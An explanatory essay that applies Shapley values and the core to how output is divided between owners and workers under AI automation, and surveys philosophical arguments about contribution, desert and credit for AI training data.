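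A worker adds 10 if the owner has already arrived and nothing otherwise. Both orders are equally likely, so the worker's Shapley value is 5. On average, five workers arrive before the owner, so the owner gets 50. In the core, each worker can receive anything from 0 to 10. This game is convex, and the Shapley value is in the middle of that range.

Workers get a larger share when they have alternatives outside the firm. *worked examples of shapley values* extends a factory example of the same form to workers who could earn something without the owner. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, explains that two players each keep what they could get alone and split the surplus from cooperating equally. The same formula works here for each worker and the owner. A worker who could make 4 alone gets 4 plus half of the remaining 6, or 7 in all, and the owner's total drops from 50 to 30. A worker who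 could make 10 alone would keep all 10.

The workers gain nothing under either rule by negotiating as a group. If all ten act as a single player, neither that player nor the owner can produce anything alone, so the Shapley value gives each side 50, which is still 5 per worker. The core still allows the workers anything from 0 to 100 in total. Negotiating together doesn't help because no worker in this game can do another's job for the owner, so the workers weren't competing with each other to begin with.

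### Two workers for one job

Suppose the owner needs only one worker and two are available. Output is 100 if the owner and at least one worker take part, so the group loses nothing if one of them leaves. The core therefore gives both workers 0 and the owner 100. Any positive wage would be unstable, because the owner could hire the other worker for slightly less.

The Shapley value gives the workers more. A worker adds something in only one of the six possible orders of arrival, when the owner comes first and that worker second. Each worker therefore gets a sixth of the output, or 16.7, and the owner gets 66.7. The worker who stays at home receives as much as the one who does the job, because the rule credits each with what they would have added had the other been absent.

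If the two workers act as one player, the owner can no longer hire one without the other, so they stop being replaceable even though their work hasn't changed. The Shapley value then gives the pair 50, up from 33.3, and the core allows them anything from 0 to 100.

Sempere criticizes the Shapley value because forming a group can change its members' total share, and says that groups lose by forming. Groups do lose when each member had a veto. If three people are all indispensable, each gets a third, and if two of them merge, their combined share falls from two thirds to a half. But replaceable workers gain by merging, as the example in this section shows, because they stop undercutting one another.

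The Shapley value and the core differ more starkly when the workforce is larger. The LessWrong post considers a factory with ten workstations, where each worker at a station produces $500 a day. With ten workers, the Shapley value gives each worker $250 and the owner $2,500. If an eleventh worker joins, the owner's share rises to $2,708 and every worker gets $208, including the one without a station. In the core, each of ten workers could receive up to $500, but eleven workers would all get zero because the factory would lose no output if any one of them left.

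Shapley studied the same kind of imbalance in a market for gloves, where a left and a right glove together are worth $1 and a single glove is worthless. The gloves can stand for workers and one-person jobs. With eight workers, each worker's value is 1.4 cents if there is one job and 34 cents if there are seven, even though competition would drive the wage to zero in both cases. Shapley credited the more numerous side because its members could collude. With seven jobs, for example, two of the eight workers might withdraw, with or without compensation, which would leave fewer workers than jobs. The value measures the potential that makes such threats effective, but it does not describe how the workers would carry them out.

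This cushion shrinks in large markets. When Shapley increased the number of traders tenfold, the values moved closer to the competitive outcome. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* (Aumann and Shapley, 1970) proves that in games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone, the core contains only the Shapley value under suitable assumptions, including constant returns to scale. The theorem requires the owners to be small too, so when a single owner faces thousands of workers, the core and the Shapley value can still divide the gains very differently.

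### When the replacement is a machine

If a robot that belongs to the owner replaces one of the two workers, the owner can make all 100 alone. The remaining worker then adds nothing to any coalition, so the worker is a null player and gets 0 under both rules. With a human rival, the worker had a Shapley value of 16.7, because the worker could arrive after the owner but before the rival. That can't happen with the robot, which always arrives with the owner. The worker also can't team up with the robot, as the two workers could with each other.

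Partial automation gives a result in between. With one robot, which can either bake or pack, the bakery's owner makes 100 loaves alone and the equivalent of 303 with all five bakers. The bakers' marginal product falls from 20 to 3, which also lowers the most a baker can get in the core. Their Shapley value falls only from 23.3 to 13.8, because the rule still averages over small crews in which a baker would be very useful. If the owner had five robots and enough packing work for everyone, each baker would add 3 loaves to a crew of any size. The Shapley value would then be 1.5, half of what a baker adds, because a baker still needs the owner's premises.

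Shapley's model of small landowners describes the same shift in a formula. Everyone supplies some land and some labor, and small plots are less efficient than one large field. A person's share of the crop is approximately

A × (share of the land) + (1 − A) × (share of the labor)

where A is the average output over all workforce sizes from zero to full, divided by output at full size. If output is already high with few workers, A is close to 1 and a person's share depends almost entirely on the land they own. Shapley was thinking about farms where labor is plentiful, but machines that can work without people have the same effect.

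### An owner who needs nobody

Suppose that under full automation, the owner of the AI systems makes 1,000 alone. Each of ten workers makes 1, whether alone, with other workers or with the owner. The whole group then makes 1,010.

Every worker adds 1 in every order of arrival, so each worker's Shapley value is 1. The core also gives each worker 1. A worker can't receive less, because they could make that much alone, and can't receive more, because the others would lose only 1 without them. The ten workers together get 10 out of 1,010, or about 1% of output. As in Restrepo's model, that share would shrink towards zero if the owner's production kept growing.

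The null-player axiom explains why the workers get so little, even though each adds something and so is not quite a null player. Additivity lets us split the game into eleven separate ventures, one for each person's output. Each worker is a null player in every venture but their own, so they get none of the 1,000 from the owner's venture and only the 1 from their own.

The game with ten needed workers had a surplus of 100 to divide, which nobody could produce alone. Here the surplus is zero, because what the parties can produce alone, 1,000 plus ten times 1, already adds up to the total. Restrepo's economy after AGI has the same structure. With no surplus to divide, both formulas give each worker the competitive wage.

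For the same reason, the workers no longer gain by combining. If all ten act as one player, that player makes 10 alone and adds 10 to what the owner makes, so it gets 10. The table compares the workers' total share when they act separately and as one player.

| Game | Shapley value, separately | Shapley value, as one | Core, separately | Core, as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten needed workers, output 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
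| Two workers for one job, output 100 | 33.3 | 50 | 0 | 0 to 100 |
| Ten workers under full automation, output 1,010 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The exact figure of 1 per worker assumes that people can produce without the owner. If they needed the owner's land or equipment even for their small product, the Shapley value would give each of them 0.5 and the core would allow anything from 0 to 1. There would again be a surplus to divide, but it would be only 10 units, and neither formula would give the workers any of the owner's 1,000.

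Serrano gives a political example with the same logic. In a parliament of 100 seats that decides by simple majority, one party has 90 seats and five others have 2 each. The large party can win every vote without the others. Both the core and the Shapley value give it all the power, though the small parties together hold a tenth of the seats.

The division also depends heavily on who counts as a player and what the owner actually contributes. If the AI systems could not exist without other people's writing, research or data, the owner might not be able to make 1,000 alone, and the calculation would have to start from a different game.

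### Mixing in an equal share

Economists have long looked for rules between pure contribution and pure equality. In 1996 Reinoud Joosten introduced the egalitarian Shapley value, which gives each player a weighted average of their Shapley value and an equal share of the total. With a weight of w on equality, player i receives

(1 − w) × φᵢ + w × v(N)/n

where v(N) is what all n players produce together. In the automated economy an equal share is 1,010 divided by eleven people, or 91.8. With w at 10%, each worker gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91.8, or about 10.1. The owner gets about 909. A small weight on equality has raised the workers' income tenfold, and almost all of that income now comes from the equal part.

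The workers' share also no longer shrinks toward zero as AI becomes more productive. If the owner made 100,000, each worker would receive about 910, and the ten together would keep roughly 9% of output however large output became.

The formula is the same as that of a flat tax whose revenue is shared equally. In *Monotonic redistribution of performance-based allocations*, Casajus (2015) considers a society that first pays people for their individual contributions and then redistributes. He imposes three conditions: redistribution costs nothing, people with equal contributions end up with equal incomes, and nobody's income falls unless their own contribution or society's total falls. In any society of more than two people, only this kind of tax satisfies all three. In the automated economy, a 10% tax raises 101, which gives each of the eleven people 9.2 on top of what they keep from their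 own product.

Tax rates of zero and 100% both satisfy Casajus's conditions, so the conditions can't show that the workers should get anything beyond their product. The assumption that redistribution is free matters more at high rates, since a real tax might discourage the owner from investing.

van den Brink, Funaki and Ju (2013), in *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism*, identify what these mixtures give up. The Shapley value is strongly monotonic, meaning that a player's share never falls if their marginal contributions don't fall, whatever happens to the total. The mixtures have this guarantee only when the total doesn't fall either. A worker whose income rises with the economy's output also loses when output drops, even if the worker adds as much as before.

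The mixtures also abandon the null-player axiom, since someone who added nothing would still get 9.2 of the automated economy's total output of 1,009. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) argues that the axiom deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The paper points out that, taken literally, the axiom would justify excluding unemployed people from national income and social security. The axiom also conflicts with John Rawls's view that the claims of the least advantaged should not depend on what they produce, and with theories that base claims on need, vulnerability or belonging to the group.

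Their replacement, null player neutrality, allows a null player to receive something, but the amount may depend only on how much the whole group makes, not on which other coalitions made it. (The full axiom covers changes to any game, including games in which the player does contribute.) Together with efficiency, symmetry and a slightly stronger form of additivity, it permits every mixture of the Shapley value and equal division, including mixtures that give equal division a negative weight. With a weight of −10%, each worker in the automated economy would have to pay the owner about 8 units. The new axiom permits a share that people have not earned by contributing, but does not require one.

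Other departures from the Shapley value give workers far more. Nowak and Radzik's solidarity value, from 1994, credits each arriving player with the average marginal contribution of everyone in the coalition at that point. A worker who arrives second, after the owner, is credited with the average of the owner's 1,000 and the worker's own 1. In the automated economy this gives each worker about 73 and the owner about 275, so the ten workers, who make 1% of the output, receive 73% of it. Such a wide range of results is a reason not to treat any of these formulas as a neutral measure of what people are due.

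An equal share also makes it matter who counts as a member, whatever they contribute. Suppose ten more people who produce nothing join the automated economy. Nobody's share changes under the Shapley value, but the 10% mixture gives each newcomer 4.8 and cuts each original worker's share from 10.1 to 5.7. Anyone who defends the equal part therefore has to justify including the newcomers by something other than the size of their contribution.

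The owner also has a practical reason to reject the mixture, which gives them 909 when they could make 1,000 by leaving. The mixture therefore lies outside the core. Van den Brink and colleagues describe a bidding procedure that leads self-interested players to these mixtures, and the results are more equal when negotiations are more likely to break down. But an owner who can make 1,000 without any agreement has no reason to enter the procedure voluntarily. The workers would need some way to keep the owner in, such as a tax the owner can't escape, and they would have to justify that tax by something other than their contribution.

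## Who deserves credit for what people and AI produce together?

Under both formulas, the owner in the automated economy got nearly everything, on the assumption that the owner needed nobody else. Whether that assumption is fair depends on how much credit belongs to the people who wrote the text AI systems learn from, worked out many of the algorithms and built the chips. Philosophers have had a similar argument about how much of a product an ordinary worker can take credit for when many people made it together.

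### The case for rewarding the difference a person makes

Mulligan and David Miller are two of the main philosophers who defend the contribution principle, and the economist N. Gregory Mankiw has defended a modern version of Clark's view. In an interview on The Inequality Podcast (2026), Mulligan says that if Anne adds twice as much as Beth to what a community garden produces, she deserves twice as much of the produce. He thinks that very high earners in the United States generally receive more than they contribute, partly because some executives gain control over their own pay, and that low earners receive less than they contribute. He also thinks that people must start with equal opportunities for rewarding merit to be just.

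The difference a person makes roughly tracks how much their work benefits others, and it may also show how important they were as a cause of the output. Behrle borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Northcott. One bag of green fertilizer adds 2 inches to a plant's height, one bag of blue adds 4, and the two together add 14. Without the green bag the plant would be 10 inches shorter, and without the blue bag it would be 12 inches shorter. The two are almost equally important, although blue adds twice as much by itself.

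The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1985 that marginal product does not show who "actually" produced what. Suppose a furniture workshop would make one fewer chair each day without a certain carpenter. That doesn't mean the carpenter built a whole chair, because the carpenter may have sanded a little of every chair. Behrle accepts this but denies that it matters, because the missing chair can still measure how important the carpenter was as a cause. In the same way, the missing 10 inches measure the importance of the green fertilizer, even though they aren't a part of the plant that the fertilizer made by itself. Sen also thought that nobody could separate the causes of a joint product, but philosophers have since proposed several ways to do it. His objection is therefore strong against Clark, who treated the difference as labor's own product, but weaker against people who use the difference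 only to compare causes.

### A house that multiplies grain

Behrle grants that we can measure what each worker contributes, but asks whether the worker can take credit for all of it. Behrle relies on the aboutness principle, which Mulligan himself accepts, and treats it as a matter of degree, so the less a fact is about someone, the less they can deserve because of it.

In Behrle's main example, a hundred workers build a house of mud and thatch that multiplies whatever anyone puts inside it. Each worker brings a little of the material, and the house would still have been built without any one person's share. Each then brings the wheat they can grow alone. Ninety-nine bring one bushel each, and the strongest brings ten. The house multiplies the wheat a hundredfold, so 109 bushels become 10,900.

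The group would have 1,000 fewer bushels if the strongest worker had brought no wheat, and 100 fewer if any one of the others had brought none. Pay by marginal product therefore gives the strongest worker ten times as much as anyone else, and the payments add up to exactly the 10,900 bushels the group has. But without the house there would be only 109 bushels, and nobody's marginal product includes anything for building it, because it would still have stood if any one builder had not helped. The credit for the house is therefore divided in proportion to the wheat each person brought, although they all did the same amount of building.

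Behrle argues that a ten-to-one split is unfair even though the house multiplies everyone's wheat by the same amount. The strongest worker's 1,000 bushels would fall to zero without her labor and to 10 without the house. The builders as a group are therefore almost as important to her marginal product as she is, and should get roughly half the credit for it. The same is true of everyone else's. If half of all the grain goes to the builders in equal shares, the strongest worker ends up with about five times as much as each of the others.

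Some philosophers would go further and divide the whole gain from cooperation equally. Each worker would keep the wheat they could have grown alone and take an equal share of the other 10,791 bushels. The table compares these rules, along with a Shapley division that assumes any 50 workers could build the house.

| Rule | Strongest worker | Each other worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal product | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
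| Half the credit to the builders | 554.5 | 104.5 | 5.3 to 1 |
| Shapley value, if 50 can build the house | 563.4 | 104.4 | 5.4 to 1 |
| Equal split of the gain from cooperation | 117.9 | 108.9 | 1.1 to 1 |

Behrle thinks a modern economy resembles the house. A television is worth something only because other people generate electricity, run shipping networks, process payments and make programs. If any one of these groups stopped work, assembling televisions would add nothing of value. Suppose a worker's marginal product is *a* and ten groups are each essential to it. Each group makes the same difference to that product as the worker does, so the groups' contributions total 10*a*.

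These amounts can add up to more than the whole because, as Behrle points out, responsibility isn't a fixed quantity that people have to divide. Two rescuers who were both essential to saving a life can each deserve full praise, because praising one leaves no less praise for the other. But money that goes to one worker is unavailable to the rest, so when several people are fully responsible for the same output, none of them can claim all of it.

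Pay by marginal product is not unfair merely because workers depend on one another. Behrle's shorter essay, *You Didn't Earn That*, explains why with two simple economies. In one, two workers are each essential to everything they make, so they have equal marginal products and receive equal pay. In the other, one worker depends on a large group whose members make almost no difference individually. That worker receives nearly all the pay, although the group as a whole is just as essential. The essay compares the group to lithium miners. Electronic devices need lithium for their batteries, but the market pays each miner only for what that miner adds. A product manager at Apple might earn thirty times as much as a miner in Zimbabwe, even after adjusting for local prices.

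### Can a better measure of contribution answer Behrle?

A high earner could reply that if she loses credit because her output depends on other people, she should gain credit because their output depends on her. Behrle answers that most individuals do little to raise other people's marginal products. Road workers make everyone more productive, but if one of them quits, the roads barely change. In the bakery, each new baker even lowers what the other bakers add. Once everyone has received credit for such effects, much of the gain from working together is left over, and Behrle sees no contribution-based objection to sharing the remainder equally.

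Dividing the remainder in proportion to these small effects would turn tiny differences in effect into large differences in share. Suppose each of 99 builders is responsible for 0.001% of the house's effect and the last builder for 0.1%. Together they account for less than 0.2%, but a proportional division would give the last builder about half of everything.

The best reply uses the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds over every order in which the group could form, rather than counting only what is lost when that person leaves the complete group. Mulligan illustrates it with a capitalist whose tools are useless without workers. The first worker to use them produces $10 and the second adds $7. Each worker has a marginal product of $7 but a Shapley value of only $4, and the capitalist's Shapley value is $9.

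Behrle does not apply the formula to the house, but the table shows that it works well there. If the house needs 50 builders, whoever arrives fiftieth gets the credit for completing it, and everyone is equally likely to be that person. The result is close to Behrle's suggestion of giving the builders half the credit. But the split depends on how many builders the house needs. If it needs ten, the strongest worker gets about 920 bushels and the others get 101 each, while if it needs 99, she gets about 127 and they get 109 each. The Shapley value can therefore reward collective work that marginal product misses, but anyone who adopts it for this reason gives up the defense of market wages.

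Behrle objects that the formula makes no sense for a whole economy. To find an investment analyst's Shapley value, we would have to ask what the analyst would add as the first person in the economy, or the thousandth. An economy that small would have no investment banks, and so no analysts. This objection is a good reason not to trust precise figures for real people, but it matters less for small examples like the house, which can still show whether a rule overlooks a group's work.

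### When nobody would miss the whole workforce

Behrle's argument supports workers whose labor matters collectively but not individually. Under full automation, their labor would no longer matter much collectively either. In Restrepo's model, once compute is plentiful, the loss if everyone stopped working would be small and no larger than the sum of what individuals add. Workers would then have no extra collective contribution for Behrle's argument to credit.

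Suppose robots can build the multiplying house, so it would go up even if all hundred workers refused to help. The workers could still bring wheat, but they could no longer say that the strongest of them got part of her harvest thanks to the others' work on the house.

In a footnote, Behrle discusses the related problem that many groups that seem essential to an economy are replaceable. If the truckers quit, for example, other people could learn to drive trucks. Behrle replies that even if a group is replaceable at one time, it won't be at some later time. This is plausible when the replacements are people, because the supply of people who can drive is limited and somebody has to do the work. It fails under full automation, because machines could replace the truckers and other machines could replace those machines.

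The argument may even weaken the claims of workers who still have jobs. If robots built the house, then almost all the value of each worker's wheat depends on the robots. The reasoning that gave the human builders half the credit would then let the workers claim only about half of their own marginal products. The other half would belong to whoever deserves credit for the robots, if anyone does.

People would still help an AI economy in other ways, such as by buying its products, since output has little value if nobody wants it. But Behrle doubts that merely having preferences can make someone deserve an economic reward. People also produce data when they use AI systems. The philosopher Goldstein and the legal scholar Salib (2026) argue that such data is no longer central to improving AI, because companies now compete to build virtual environments in which models learn by doing.

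Even someone without a job contributes by obeying the law, because owners can profit from a data center only if other people leave it alone. Behrle is wary of this argument because every human achievement depends on social institutions, and we don't usually conclude that nobody deserves credit for anything. Everyone also benefits from the same rules. If people stranded on an island all keep the peace and one of them then gathers more food, the others' good behavior does not obviously entitle them to part of it.

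The second reason is weaker when a few people own nearly everything, because everyone else is following rules that mainly benefit the owners. Behrle allows that this asymmetry might matter. But Restrepo counts keeping order as work that compute would eventually do. If machines could guard the data centers, public restraint would also matter less.

Once human labor is no longer needed, people's claims to credit rest mostly on what they did before full automation. Desert depends on past contributions, so a builder who helped put up a house keeps that claim even if a machine later overtakes them. Marginal product, by contrast, measures what would change if someone withdrew now. It is zero for builders who have already gone home, even if the house would not exist without them.

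### What capital adds and what its owner does

Under full automation, removing the compute would stop almost all production, so compute would contribute by far the most. *Reframing the Labor Question* (Ellerman 2017), a critique of the theory that competition pays people what they produce, cites Milton Friedman as a defender of paying each person according to "what he and the instruments he owns produces". That phrase gives the owner credit for what the instruments produce without explaining why.

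The philosopher Jeppe von Platz (2021), in *The Principle of Merit and the capital-labour split*, poses a dilemma for people who defend capitalism on grounds of merit. He argues that the sense of contribution that matches how an idealized market divides income between capital and labor isn't a plausible standard of merit, and that the market won't tend to divide income according to a standard that is plausible.

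In the bakery, removing the ovens stopped production, but removing an idle owner changed nothing. Shareholders in a data center can be like that owner. A competitive market pays them according to what the computers add, so their income is weak evidence of what they have done themselves.

Mulligan makes the same distinction when he discusses inheritance. Someone who inherits $10 million and invests it in bonds might receive half a million dollars a year. Mulligan accepts that the money contributes to the economy but denies that this is the heir's contribution. He therefore supports very high inheritance taxes. His position shows that the contribution principle does not have to favor owners, although people often use it that way.

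Many owners themselves contribute by saving money they could have spent, looking for good investments and managing companies. Carver's defense of people who save and invest applies fairly to those who paid for the first data centers. But under full automation, machines could also choose investments and run firms, so an owner who still made those decisions would be in the same position as the bakers. The owner's remaining claim would rest mainly on having saved and invested in the past.

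Owners might add that they keep contributing every year they reinvest their income instead of spending it. This is true, and it can be a real sacrifice for someone with modest savings, but it is much less of one for someone who owns more than they could ever consume. The value of the investment also depends on how productive the machines are, which may have nothing to do with how much the owner gave up.

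Owning capital doesn't automatically mean owning the product. Ellerman gives the example of the carmaker Studebaker leasing one of its plants to another company. The cars would belong to the company that paid for the lease, the labor and the materials. Similarly, an AI developer that rents compute owns the services it sells, while the owner of the computers receives only rent. Contracts determine who owns the output, but they don't establish who deserves it.

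Ellerman proposes that the law should assign a product to whoever is responsible for it, just as a court assigns guilt to whoever is responsible for a crime. In a factory, that means everyone who works there, including managers. They would jointly own the output and owe the cost of the materials they used up. Ellerman excludes machines because a tool bears no responsibility for what someone does with it. Applied to a fully automated factory, his principle would leave very few claimants. It might give the whole output to the few people who decide what the machines should make, leaving everyone else little better off.

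Rewarding contribution might also mean giving the output to the AI systems themselves. In their analysis of taxation, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe a possible stage in which autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources. If contributing were enough to deserve a share, these systems would deserve most of the output. But a bakery's ovens also contribute a lot to its output, and nobody owes them a share of it. A claimant must be the kind of being that can deserve things, and we can't tell whether an AI system is one from how much it produces.

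The fact that AI systems owe their abilities to their developers is not enough to deny them credit, because people also owe many of their abilities to parents and teachers. Ellerman objects to renting people because they cannot transfer responsibility for their actions to whoever hires them, as a truck's owner can transfer its use. If AI systems were responsible agents in the same sense, his objection would seem to apply to renting them too. Whether or not AI systems deserve credit, most people would still lack a claim to a share based on their own contribution.

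### The people whose work trained the models

The text that AI companies use to train models resembles the mud and thatch. A model could not have been made without the articles, posts and reviews that people wrote, but leaving out any one person's would have barely changed it. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) similarly argues that, in the market for data, one person's data is worth little in their own hands, because only someone with an enormous amount of data can get much value from it.

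Actual payments follow this pattern. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) analyzed 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators, the companies that collect and resell other people's data. Documented royalties for creators rounded to zero, although the terms of many deals were opaque. If Behrle is right, we should expect low payments when a market pays members of an essential group one at a time, so these payments are not evidence that the creators deserve little.

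An internal memo that circulated at the AI company Anthropic in 2021 similarly suggested giving data producers a stake in the trained model in proportion to their contribution. RadicalxChange reports that the memo, which became public as a court exhibit, described AI companies as using widely distributed human labor while "in the long run making the human labor obsolete". It adds that no AI company has given data producers such a stake.

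Pricing every sentence would be very expensive and may not be necessary. RadicalxChange describes a proposal by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez to estimate credit for whole kinds of data. A developer's chosen mix of sources would determine how to divide the payment, and the measured relationship between data and performance would determine how large the payment is. This suits Behrle's argument, in which the credit belongs to a group from the start. Each group would still have to decide how to divide its share among its members.

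How much credit these people deserve also depends on whether we imagine human writing vanishing now or never having existed. If it vanished tomorrow, models already trained would keep working, but without it there would never have been any language models. Training in virtual environments makes the first loss smaller but does not undo the second, because developers often start with models that have already learned from human text. The second comparison seems more relevant to desert, which concerns what people have done. But it may exaggerate their credit, because it also removes everything later researchers built on that writing.

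Defenders of AI companies could say that many writers were already paid for their work or gave it away. That answer is reasonable for someone who sold an article knowing it might train a model. It is less convincing for people who wrote before anyone expected this use, because the price they accepted reflected only what readers and publishers wanted at the time.

Not everyone would have a claim based on past work, and such claims would not last. Some people have written almost nothing that a model could learn from, and children born after full automation will have contributed nothing to it. Behrle holds that the dead have no claim to current output, and Mulligan's view of inheritance implies that descendants don't deserve a share for what their ancestors did. The same is true of the heirs of people who founded AI companies or bought compute. If full automation lasted for several generations,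 almost nobody alive would have contributed enough to deserve much of the output, whether or not they owned the machines.

A broader argument treats AI as an inheritance that belongs to everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) notes that content from billions of internet users helped shape the material behind modern models, and those users in turn relied on languages, mathematics and science that earlier generations developed. Since no living person created most of this, one could argue that nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. This argument supports equal shares by denying that anyone deserves more, so it does not show that each person has contributed. It also gives no obvious reason to limit the shares to one country. Participants in the discussion behind the RadicalxChange essay worried that a national dividend would poorly suit something built from a global society.

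### What do AI companies deserve?

In August 2026, Mulligan announced the paper *What Do AI Companies Deserve?* in a mailing-list message titled *AI distribution and Shapley value* (Mulligan 2026). The paper applies his theory to AI companies, including both the leading developers and ordinary firms that use AI in production. Mulligan argues that these companies do not deserve all of their income because they did not contribute some important elements of their models, including the public training data and part of the algorithms.

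He uses the Shapley value to separate what developers add, such as fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to particular uses), from what other people or the public supply. He concludes that the limit on what companies deserve is robust and that the income they deserve is plausibly small. He also proposes a tax based on how capable an AI system is.

An example with illustrative figures, not Mulligan's, shows how such a calculation can work, though the result depends heavily on the setup. Suppose a model is worth 100 and requires public data, public algorithms and a developer's work, so that it is worthless if any of the three is missing. Each then has a Shapley value of 33.3, so the developer deserves a third of the income.

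The developer's share changes if we describe the same model differently. If we divide the public data into books, websites and computer code, all of them essential, there are five contributors and the developer gets 20. If we keep the data as one item but list the developer's engineering and compute separately, the developer supplies two of four essential inputs and gets 50. The second description also assumes that a company contributes whatever its computers add, which von Platz's dilemma calls into question.

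The table shows how other assumptions affect the result. All but the first game treat public data and algorithms as one contributor.

| Assumption | Developer's share of 100 |
|---|---|
| Public data, public algorithms and the developer's work are three essential inputs | 33.3 |
| The public and the developer are both essential | 50 |
| The developer could make a model worth 40 without the public | 70 |
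| Two developers could each do the whole job | 16.7 each |
| The developer's work always comes last | 100 |

The third row matters more as models come to learn by doing. If a developer could build a model worth 90 without public data or algorithms, its share would rise to 95. Whether it could do so again depends on what we remove. A company might train its next model with no new public data but still rely on older models that learned from such data. The company deserves nearly everything if we remove only the new data, but much less if we also remove the old.

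The fourth row reflects competition between developers. When several companies can build similar models, the world would lose little if one of them had never existed. That weakens any single company's claim, even if its founders seem exceptional. But under Behrle's argument, developers as a group regain some of this credit, because they too may be essential as a group even if each one is replaceable. It would be inconsistent to apply the argument to writers but not to engineers.

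The last row follows because, when every input is essential, the formula gives all the credit to whoever arrives last and completes the model. It might seem natural to consider only orders in which the public's data and algorithms come first, since they existed before the developer used them, but the public would then receive no credit. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), which develops a version of the Shapley value for production in stages, explains that such a calculation must specify which contributions to value separately, which can come before others, and what each combination would be worth.

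Researchers who divide credit for working systems have to make choices that affect who gets it. *AME* (2026) divides the value of an image generator among the training images, the base model and the fine-tuning. When a combination of these lacks a base model, the method substitutes a default such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, so the base model gets credit only for improving on the default. It would get much more credit if there were no default. The method also penalizes contributors who do well only in small combinations, because the ordinary formula can give them credit that the researchers consider undeserved.

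Mulligan's general conclusion that a developer deserves less than the full income is still fairly secure. It holds in every game in the table except the one that fixes the order in the developer's favor. His further claim that the deserved income is small needs more support, since under reasonable assumptions the developer's share ranges from a sixth of the income to well over half.

Even if the developers' share is small, the rest does not necessarily belong to the public. Some of the algorithms came from researchers at rival companies, and much of the data came from particular people who may have their own claims. But Mulligan may not need to show that anyone else deserves the money. In *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?* (2018; abstract on PhilArchive), he argues that people do not deserve economic rents, which are income that doesn't reflect a contribution, and that justice does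 not forbid confiscating them. A government could therefore take the undeserved part of an AI company's income without wronging the company, but it would need another principle to decide who should receive the money.

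## Does a share near zero refute the contribution principle?

When a principle would give almost everyone almost nothing, it is natural to suspect that the principle is wrong. The zero-share argument turns this suspicion into three premises about income (control over AI is a separate matter):

- Scope: a correct principle for dividing income holds under full automation as well as today.
- Result: under full automation most people would contribute almost nothing, so the contribution principle would give them almost nothing.
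- Judgment: it would be unjust for most people to get almost nothing from such a productive economy.

If all three are true, contribution is not the right basis for dividing income, or at least not the only one. It could still be one basis among several, because the judgment is about people's total income, and someone who gets almost nothing for what they contribute could still get plenty for another reason.

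"Almost nothing" can mean a tiny fraction of output or a tiny amount of goods. In Restrepo's model, workers can earn as much as before while their share of output shrinks towards zero. If their wages still buy a decent life, any injustice must lie in the inequality. If wages fall below subsistence, as Trammell thinks they might, any injustice lies in the workers' deprivation. The argument against the contribution principle is strongest if wages collapse, because more people would call it unjust for a rich society to let its members starve than to let some become a thousand times richer than others.

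The result premise also depends on who gets credit for what the machines produce. In the automated economy described earlier, one owner's AI systems make 1,000 units and ten workers make 1 each. Suppose the owner does no work and that owning something doesn't count as contributing. The workers are then the only contributors, and if the whole output were divided in proportion to contribution, each would get 101. But if one of them made 2 units instead of 1, that worker would get about 184 and the others about 92 each. It is hard to believe that someone deserves 92 more units of income than the others for making one more unit.

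A defender of the principle can avoid this by saying that nobody deserves more for their contribution than the amount they add. Each worker then deserves 1, and nobody has a contribution-based claim to the other 1,000. On this reading, almost everyone, including the idle owner, deserves almost nothing under the principle.

### People who cannot work

Critics raised the same objection about people who are unable to work long before anyone expected full automation. In 1875 Marx attacked a draft party program that said the proceeds of labor belong "undiminished with equal right to all members of society". He asked whether this included members who do not work. If they are included, workers can't keep everything they produce, and if they aren't, not all members have equal rights.

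The objection is most serious for theories that treat justice as an agreement people make for mutual advantage. According to Australian Book Review's review of Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), these theories imply that people may owe compassion, but not justice, to those too weak to offer anything in return. Silvers and Stein, who also review the book, ask why productive people would agree to cooperate with people who contribute nothing. Nussbaum challenges the assumption behind that question.

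The Hedgehog Review's *Human Dignity and Justice* (2007) lists the assumptions that Nussbaum rejects: that the parties to the agreement are rational and equal in power and resources, that they are also the people it protects, and that they cooperate for mutual advantage. She argues that these assumptions shut out many disabled people and all nonhuman animals. Her alternative, the capabilities approach, starts from what a person must be able to do and be to live with dignity, and requires society to secure a minimum of each capability for everyone.

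Her criticism applies only partly to automation. A baker replaced by a robot can still reason and negotiate, but the owner no longer gains anything by agreeing. One common defense of contract theories doesn't help the baker, who can consent but has nothing to offer. Eggers points out in *Applied ethics* that modern contract theorists have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind, so they need not exclude people who are unable to consent.

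Nussbaum's own theory protects the baker, because a person's dignity doesn't depend on whether a machine can do their job. But it guarantees only a minimum, so an owner in the automated economy could pay for everyone's basic capabilities and keep the rest, however large.

### Gauthier's bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier accepted the exclusion of non-contributors more openly than most. Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004) reprints part of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and a reply by Allen Buchanan, "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990).

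Gauthier tries to derive morality from self-interest. He argues that people who care nothing for each other would still accept limits on their behavior if everyone gained from them, and that morality consists of the limits rational bargainers would accept. Each person's stake in a bargain is the difference between the least they would accept and the most they could get before the others would do better without them. A fair bargain makes the largest concession, measured as a fraction of that person's stake, as small as possible.

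Suppose an owner and a worker can make 100 together and neither can make anything alone. Each has a stake of 100, so each concedes half and gets 50. If a machine lets the owner make 90 alone, the two have only 10 left to bargain over, and the worker gets 5. Once the owner can make 100 alone, they have nothing to bargain over.

Gauthier does not add that the owner should help the worker anyway. His theory has "no place for duties that are strictly redistributive in their effects". He foresaw that technology could leave more people outside the bargain, though he was thinking of medicine. He thought technology had once allowed more and more people to raise average well-being, but was beginning to allow ever larger transfers to people who lowered it. He meant mainly disabled people, and wrote that people who lower the average are not party to the moral relationships his theory supports.

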